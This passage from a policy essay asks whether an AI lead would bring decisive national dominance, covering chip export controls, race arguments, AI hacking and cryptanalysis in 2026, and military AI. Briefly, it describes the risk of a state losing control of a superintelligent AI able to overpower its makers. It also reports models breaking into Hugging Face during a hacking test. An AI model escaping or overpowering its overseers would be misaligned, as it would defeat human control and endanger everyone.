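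| Weights of the best models | Strict controls | Planned a licence in 2025, dropped it in 2026 |

McGuire's example of the gap in the third row is Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, which could buy chips freely and was a major supplier to Megaspeed.

The administration has a serious argument for selling chips to China. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei. Huawei then has more money for research and more programmers writing software for its chips, and eventually it can sell those chips to the rest of the world. If the Chinese company buys an older American chip instead, its engineers keep using Nvidia's software, Nvidia gets the money, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply. When BIS announced the November rule, it still listed global adoption of American technology among its aims. Huang told the senators that the world's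 AI should run on American technology, and that Americans should always get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else.

The argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology has a weakness even on its own terms. Huawei has been able to sell every good chip it can make, so Nvidia's sales add to China's compute without taking many customers from Huawei. China's leaders have also decided to replace American chips whether or not they can buy them. More importantly, technological dependence is valuable over ten or twenty years. Officials who expected somebody to build a decisive AI within five years would have strong reason to deny China chips now, whatever software Chinese engineers might be using in 2040 as a result.

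Trump could have expected AI to bring lasting dominance and still sold the chips under pressure from China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the trade talks that followed. If Trump had to choose between selling chips and letting factories close, the sale is weaker evidence that he expected little from AI. But that pressure doesn't explain why he asked for a cut of the revenue.

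Members of Congress are generally more alarmed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy" and that the rule would protect America's lead in AI. The rule is poor evidence that Trump has come to share his view, because it appeared during a smuggling scandal, when doing nothing would have been politically damaging.

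The controls as a whole fit the middle expectation, that AI gives a military edge. The US government has tried to keep China a generation or two behind, but has been willing to give up some of that lead for money or minerals. Biden's officials were closer to the strongest expectation, especially in their last week, but they too let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

### China turns down Nvidia

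Beijing resisted the chips that Trump offered. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the H20 came back on sale, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "back door" for spying or remote control. Officials then pressed companies not to buy it. In September they told the biggest companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China, and by November they had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

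The restrictions eased a little in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that officials began approving H200 imports individually, though most of each buyer's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) points out that most of the licensed chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Nvidia seems to have expected little from the change, since it was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China when the first chips shipped (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

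Beijing chose to protect Huawei's market and accept less compute for several years. The 580,000 H200s that Washington licensed would have had three to four times the processing power of all the chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the others should have bought them all and worried about self-reliance later. Beijing's choice is sensible if the contest will be long.

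The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, however, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad and get some from smugglers. American supply was also unreliable, since Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within four months. A Chinese official who expected AI to be decisive might reasonably refuse to build the country's programme on chips that an American president could cut off, particularly after the US commerce secretary had talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

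### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. Announcement No. 48 (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) lists 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect.

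The proposed bans are narrow. According to Xinhua, they include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, while tools that use AI to find security flaws would need a licence. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the bans also include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. Designs for some advanced AI chips would need a licence.

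The exemptions are much broader. The controls don't cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. They also don't cover access to a Chinese model through a website, app or API, even when the model is on the restricted list. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but the ministry promised nearly automatic approval for open-source releases and for Chinese companies' own overseas data centres. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

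These exemptions, like Washington's encouragement of open-weight models, fit badly with an expectation of lasting dominance. So does the rest of the list, which includes gene therapies and methods of making solar cells. China wants to keep these because they are valuable, and nobody expects them to bring global dominance. The parts about malware and defence suggest that officials also see military uses worth guarding.

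Some officials appear to want to go further. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would have been the best evidence so far that Beijing was moving towards the strongest expectation, but the October draft leaves online access open. China's conduct fits the weakest expectation for most AI, that its value comes from selling and using it widely, and the middle expectation for a short list of military and security applications.

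## The case that a lead in advanced AI would be decisive

Governments that act as though AI will bring only a military edge may be underrating it. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that they are. He had worked on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI until the company fired him two months earlier. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thought nothing would make up for falling behind in superintelligence, whereas a country that lags in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other weapons.

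### How a lead of months could become a gap of years

The argument starts with AI taking over AI research. A company whose model is as good as its researchers can run many copies of it, day and night. Aschenbrenner expected the copies to fit a decade of progress into a year or less. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building its own successor without human help.

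An invented example shows why this matters for a race. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and each one's research becomes ten times faster on the day its AI takes over the work. The table gives each developer's progress in months of work at the old human pace, starting on the day the leader automates its research.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
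|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| 6 | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 126 | 66 | 60 |

The follower automates its research six months after the leader does. By then, the six-month lead has grown to five years' work. After that, the gap stays the same unless the leader's better models speed up its research further, and researchers disagree about how much they would.

In calendar time, however, the follower is still only six months behind. The follower's AI can do in month twelve whatever the leader's could do in month six. The leader has each new ability to itself for half a year, so whether its lead is decisive depends on how much a country can do in that time.

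### What the leader would do with its lead

Aschenbrenner expected the leader to use its automated scientists for weapons research and make a century of military progress in under ten years. Each year of lead would then equal more than a decade of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30. He estimated that the gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991 was about that size. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

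The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a battle, but much weaker evidence that it lets the winner impose its will. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, partly because George H. W. Bush chose not to march on Baghdad. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. And the coalition had spent years building its equipment and learning to use it, whereas a design for a better tank is no help in a war that starts next month.

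Aschenbrenner proposed solving the production problem with robots. Once AI could run factories, he thought, the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But somebody has to build the first robot factories, so this route needs a lead of years.

He also described a quicker route, in which a lead of "mere months" might be enough. The first superintelligent systems might hack and shut down a rival's armed forces before the leading side had put AI to wide use or built anything large. Other possibilities he listed were small drone swarms that could threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons.

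Amodei imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and would make ten decisions for every one of ours. He thought it could probably break into any computer system, make sense of the world's electronic communications and give its owner excellent strategic advice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

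The argument's last step is that rivals could not respond in time. Militaries have usually found countermeasures to new weapons, and cyber defence might improve along with cyber attack, but Amodei replied that the countermeasures would themselves need comparably powerful AI. A country without it, he thought, could not match the leader's drones in number or quality, or patch its systems as fast as the leader broke into them. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, he feared a "runaway advantage" that others would struggle to overcome.

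Aschenbrenner himself gave good reasons to doubt that an American lead would last long enough to be decisive. He thought China could make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, and he noted that it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has in total. He considered American laboratories so insecure that Chinese spies could take their best ideas, some of which a researcher could pass on in a one-hour call. If China also stole the model weights, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might run it faster by taking fewer precautions. His argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on America protecting its laboratories far better than it does now.

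### What they have changed since

Amodei has revised his position the most. In October 2024, his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. He hoped the democracies could make a temporary advantage durable and bring about an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

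By January 2026 he was more worried that the lead would be decisive and less comfortable about who might hold it. He still wanted democracies to win and compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But he now ranked AI-equipped democracies second on his list of dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and included AI companies, his own among them. He wanted to forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and feared armies of drones that a handful of people could command. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar limits became public the following month. He also thought withholding chips could delay China by a few years at most, after which it would make its own. That delay would matter much more if powerful AI arrived within those years.

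Amodei has a commercial interest in weakening Chinese competitors, and Aschenbrenner now has money at stake because he founded a fund that invests in AI. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts to which Aschenbrenner had attached dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security at the laboratories and take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. So far it has loosened export controls and let the laboratories audit themselves. His political forecast has failed, but that doesn't show he was wrong about what superintelligence could do.

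Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it, so instead of recommending a race, they proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another. Hendrycks has continued to defend the proposal. In August 2025 Schmidt co-wrote an article in the *New York Times* warning that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave America behind China in using existing AI, which is close to the view that adoption matters more than invention. Wang moved to Meta that summer to lead its attempt to build superintelligence.

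### Why the same premise may make racing self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and ask whether a state that believes this should race. They say such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability and the power to break nuclear deterrence. The case for racing also depends on governments understanding what is at stake and caring above all about survival. They conclude that if all these assumptions hold, racing is a terrible idea.

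One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war, because a rival may attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes will not escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk. The rivals might fail to understand the implications of superintelligence, which contradicts the assumption that governments are informed. The racing state might keep its project secret, which is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rivals might believe they can still win, in which case the race is close and the racing state may lose it.

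Even if the state avoids war, it may lose control of the AI it has built. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers. The sudden leap in capability that would make the AI decisive would leave its makers little time to notice and correct a fault, and racing a rival would leave them even less. If the state keeps control, the few people who direct the AI will have power over their fellow citizens that no court or parliament could check. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

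Katzke and Futerman describe the race between governments to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Two governments in a trust dilemma would need a reliable way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy.

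That last claim is less plausible now. Companies build their strongest models in commercial data centres and sell versions of them to the public, so an inspector would have trouble telling a superintelligence project from a software business. The trust dilemma also depends on how serious a government thinks the dangers are. A government that is confident it can control its AI and doubts that its rivals would attack will prefer winning to mutual restraint, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma instead.

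China and Russia don't behave as though the first country to build superintelligence will rule them, so at present they have little reason to attack American data centres. An American race to build superintelligence might therefore be safer than Katzke and Futerman expect while those rivals remain unconvinced. But they could change their minds quickly, most likely when the American project is close to success.

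### The reply of those who would race anyway

Those who would race anyway agree that racing is dangerous, but they don't believe the other side will stop. Aschenbrenner, who wrote six months before Katzke and Futerman, called the hope of a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he said, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more gained nothing. With superintelligence, a side that secretly got a few months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. Amodei also sees no way to enforce a ban, and doubts that anybody could persuade China to stop.

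Both men argue that a large lead is safest. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years, because a country only two months ahead would have to rush, while one two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control. In his plan, once America was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei likewise wants to use the few years that chip controls might gain to build AI more carefully.

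This answers the worry about losing control better than the worry about war. An attack would make most sense for China just when America was clearly about to win, and Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. He hoped the deal would tempt Beijing before it acted, but Beijing would have to trust a country that could soon break any promise it liked. The leader also might not spend its lead on safety if companies at home were competing too. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race will get a machine that nobody controls.

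Much of this disagreement depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating in time. If they could, Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty would be much weaker. Otherwise, two governments that both wanted restraint might race anyway.

### The evidence from hacking

Most of the argument can't be tested for now because nobody has built superintelligence. The exception is the quicker route through hacking and codebreaking, where a better model can have an effect with hardly any new equipment. If a few months' lead were ever decisive, it would probably be in these areas first.

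In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could both find flaws in software and work out how to use them to break in, without human help.

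The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real, and about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That is a large jump for one model, and a government with sole access to it could have done a lot of spying in seven months.

No company kept this hacking ability to itself for long. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest skills at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two companies measure hacking ability differently, but OpenAI's announcement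 came about five months after the first.

People who defend computer networks expect attackers to catch up quickly. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks was "not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave organisations a similar time to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the companies urging organisations to use the "defenders' window", the period in which defenders can repair software before attackers have equally good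 tools. Many of the signatories sell security or AI, so they gain from urgency, but the leading AI companies' public position is that their lead over attackers is a matter of months.

Project Glasswing also used up the advantage that the model created. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair, including Chinese ministries and banks. A leading country that wanted to dominate would have to keep the flaws secret and leave its own hospitals and power stations exposed, since it runs much of the same software. Intelligence agencies have always faced this choice on a small scale, and a more capable model increases both the advantage of keeping flaws secret and the danger of leaving them unrepaired.

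### The evidence from cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. A country that could read everyone else's secrets while keeping its own would have a great advantage. In the first week of December 2026, many people feared that someone had gained that advantage.

Two separate discoveries caused the alarm. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to the newer standards faster, because AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Eight technology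 companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies behind the second discovery, said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards. The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods or the dates of discovery.

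Outsiders therefore don't know how serious the weaknesses are. The weaknesses might only undermine some assumptions behind the affected standards, or they might break the standards completely (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, called the discovery "a big deal". He advised people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods that protect most online traffic (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

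The strongest evidence in the episode against a decisive lead is that two companies found the weaknesses separately, so neither had a monopoly even among American laboratories. But both companies are American and use similar methods and enormous amounts of compute, so their similar results are weak evidence of how close a Chinese laboratory might be. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". That is plausible, since the best Chinese models are only some months behind, but the companies also had an interest in saying so because they were arguing against restrictions on their research.

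The companies also told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. So for some unknown period, Washington knew something about the world's codes that Beijing and Moscow may not have known. The early stage of a decisive advantage might look like this, yet the NSA publicly urged a switch to different codes. A government that thought it could dominate its rivals by reading their messages would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Officials may have decided that America had more secrets to lose than to gain, or that rivals would soon make the same discovery. Rumours were already spreading, which limited their choice. The warning also didn't end the opportunity, since the NSA could urge Americans to switch and keep breaking the codes that others still used.

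The newer, post-quantum encryption standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the older ones' weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most organisations are slower, and a ministry with old equipment might take a decade. The newer standards are also less secure than they looked. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum scheme that nobody yet relied on. The company's 30 November papers concern two other post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which the US government has adopted for exchanging secret keys. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) writes that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the best protection is being able to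 replace any algorithm quickly.

A close parallel is the Second World War, when British codebreakers read German messages encrypted with Enigma machines, which helped to win the Battle of the Atlantic. When German submarines adopted a machine with a fourth rotor in February 1942, the codebreakers lost access to their messages for about ten months. The British advantage was enormous, but it depended on the Germans not changing their machines. The NSA has just told the whole world to change its encryption.

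A short lead in codebreaking can do lasting damage. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. New encryption standards can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. A state that could break an old cipher for only a few months could learn the names of agents or the details of weapons, and it would keep that knowledge afterward. Such secrets might be very useful in a war, although they become less useful as agents retire and armies buy new equipment.

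The evidence from 2026 suggests that two companies briefly shared a lead, which defenders can largely close given time. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose argument concerns machines far more capable than these models. It supports part of what he said, since AI did produce a sudden jump in a militarily useful skill before governments had prepared.

A discovery that left defenders with no secure codes to switch to would be much better evidence of a decisive lead. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the internet is already replacing its old ones and will learn which of the new ones to trust. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems these codes depend on. If one country's AI did that and its government kept the secret,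 rival governments would have to go back to couriers and codebooks to communicate securely, and the leading government could read the rest of their traffic.

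## The case that the advantage would be limited and slow

Most sources of national power need factories, trained people and new ways of working as well as a discovery. Codebreaking is an exception, since a government with a codebreaking model could begin reading messages almost at once. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks these requirements are why the country that uses a technology most widely often gains more than the country that leads in inventing it.

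### Invention and use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the largest gains from a technological revolution come from spreading a general-purpose technology through hundreds of industries. This takes decades, and no country can monopolise the technology in the meantime. The countries that do best, he argues, have many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local problems. Ding rejects what he calls leading-sector theory, which holds that a revolution creates a few fast-growing industries and that the country that dominates them early gets most of the benefit.

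Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain in output per head. Leading-sector theorists credit this to new science-based industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. Germany excelled at these, and just before the First World War its companies made nearly 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet German output per head was still about a quarter below Britain's.

Ding credits American machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. Gunmakers developed many of them, and the techniques spread over several decades to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and finally cars. Britain had access to the same machines. In the 1850s its government sent a committee to inspect American armouries and bought American equipment for its rifle factory at Enfield. But American colleges trained mechanical engineers in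 large numbers, while British firms relied mostly on apprenticeship. By 1907 American industry used about twice as much machinery per worker as British industry.

This history is better evidence that the advantage would come slowly than that it would be limited. Britain did not fall under American control, and conceded naval parity only in 1922. But by 1945 the United States, whose factories the war had spared, made around half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs. A country that adopted AI better than its rivals for 50 years might also end up close to dominance, but its rivals would have had plenty of time to respond.

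Ding's account of Japan is closer to Washington's present worries. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding thinks Japan fell short because Americans used computers more widely and trained more people to program them. Japan's stock and property markets also crashed at the start of the 1990s, and it is hard to tell how much each cause mattered.

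One objection is that Washington now restricts who can buy the best chips, whereas Britain could order American lathes. Britain once imposed similar restrictions, banning the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English mill, emigrated anyway in 1789 and built cotton-spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Nobody could reproduce an advanced chip from memory, so this history is only partly reassuring to a country subject to the controls.

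Ding concentrates on economic power because he considers it the most "fungible" kind, meaning a country can convert it into other kinds, including military strength (ChinaTalk podcast, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*). *Engines of Power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies the theory to armed forces, with electricity as the main example. Navies used electricity for lighting and signalling in the late nineteenth century, but needed decades to build it into radio, radar and gun control. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change armed forces in a similar way, through many separate uses, and to favour countries with a broad civilian industry to draw on.

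Ding doesn't expect this to favour China. He argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies through its economy. If he is right, Beijing has chosen the right goal in targeting AI adoption, but the United States may reach it first.

### From a capable model to finished work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of the argument about AI itself in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what it is good for. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits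 on how fast it can go, and a better model removes few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though its drawbacks are obvious.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but access is weak evidence of how many use it or for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI's abilities will stop improving, so a new breakthrough doesn't refute them. Their argument is therefore hard to test except with evidence about use.

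In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Lauren Kahn and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, warned that America was neglecting the AI it already had, as Eric Schmidt had that summer. They also thought that superintelligence was unlikely soon. Their technical doubts look weaker after a year in which models found flaws in cryptography that human experts had missed. But their advice that governments use the AI they already have doesn't depend on those doubts, because an agency that struggles to use a good model may also struggle to use a better one.

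AI has gone furthest in the software industry, which makes it the best place to measure the gap between AI activity and output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how a large rise in coding speed can produce a small rise in releases. Suppose writing code is a share *s* of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, takes as long as before. Each release then takes 1 − *s* + *s*/2.8 of the old time. For releases to rise by 30 per cent, *s* must be about 36 per cent. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of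 the work would remain.

The model is crude. Coding activity can increase without coding getting faster, and some of the extra code may be worthless. Companies may also need several years to reorganise around AI, as factory owners did around electric motors, in which case the 30 per cent will grow. Still, software companies have skilled staff, few physical constraints and customers who accept updates every week, so most ministries and armies will probably find it harder to turn AI into results.

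### From finished work to power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks what its owner would gain. He argues that AGI would bring no power by itself. It would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not produce power at all. He names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects.

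Not all of these mechanisms favour the leader. The gains from growth depend on adoption, and some of them go abroad because foreigners buy the leader's products and copy its methods. A country that loses control of its AI may be the first to suffer, and one that automates its offices quickly may face unemployment and unrest before its rivals do. Stokes wants Washington to cushion AGI's effects on society for that reason. He also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That would be futile against an opponent with a decisive strategic advantage, so he evidently thinks the country in second place would have time to recover.

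*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) examines the military and information mechanisms more closely. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies war, separates AGI's potential to make smarter decisions than people from its potential to make faster ones.

Weisiger argues that smarter decisions would not guarantee victory, because a competent enemy varies its behaviour so that no single plan is sure to beat it. Germany conquered France in 1940 through deception, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed. Against a well-prepared defence, even the best plan of attack may bring very heavy losses.

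The comparison with games is less reassuring than Weisiger suggests. Poker players also vary their behaviour to avoid being predictable, and computers now beat the best professionals. But the computers win over thousands of hands, and a general gets only a few chances to win a war.

Faster decisions would matter most on the battlefield, where AI could direct swarms of drones or track everything that moves. Weisiger expects the enemy to attack any such system first. The side with AGI would then have to replace its equipment constantly, so its factories' output would limit what its software could achieve.

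He also doubts that a conventional victory would give the winner what it wanted. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred governments there. He thinks propaganda written by AGI might not help, because no message is phrased well enough to persuade people to act against their core interests. People might resist more if they suspected that a machine had written the propaganda.

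### What AI did in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025) divides future warfare into four contests that AI could tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. If two countries both had AI, for example, it might make forces easier to find than to hide without helping either country more than the other.

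Israel's army was far more advanced than Hamas's forces in Gaza. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. In 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database. Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war and tens of thousands of Palestinian deaths.

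American forces used AI on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude to Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, raised it to 5,000. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If the figures are comparable, the software could process that many in three days. With targeting this fast, the speed of the campaign depended on aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions.

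Steckler, a former army aviation officer, concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success. He compares the target count to the count of bombs dropped on Vietnam. The wars in Gaza and Iran did not test superintelligence, but in both, a technologically superior army fought a weaker one, and finding targets many times faster did not by itself produce the political result the stronger side wanted.

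The war in Ukraine is a better guide to how long an advantage lasts, because the two armies are closer to equal. AI guidance can steer a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. According to a 2025 report from CSIS, another Washington research organisation, which Steckler cites, this guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit that needed five to ten drones to get one through now needs one or two. One Ukrainian company supplies guidance modules for $300 each.

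That is a very large effect for the price, but the strikes are still imprecise, and every unmanned system needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Small drones can't carry much computing power, and the best object-recognition models that fit on them perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. In January 2026 the head of the company that makes the $300 modules called claims about drone swarms "overstated".

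Both sides also adapt quickly. When jamming became severe, they began flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect. They deceive cameras with inflatable weapons and fake bunkers, and heat sensors with special cloaks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided shell, fell from about 70 per cent when it first reached Ukraine to 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia adjusted its jamming. Excalibur doesn't use AI, and AI guidance may keep its advantage for longer because it is partly a response to jamming. But Russia already gets the same Nvidia processors that Ukrainian drones use, through grey-market suppliers.

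The leading military power can copy a rival's weapon, as the United States did with Iran's Shahed drone. An American company, SpektreWorks, reverse engineered the Shahed and won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. Its version was flying in combat less than a year later. The case shows that armies sometimes adopt technology quickly, but it also suggests that a useful weapon does not remain one country's secret for long.

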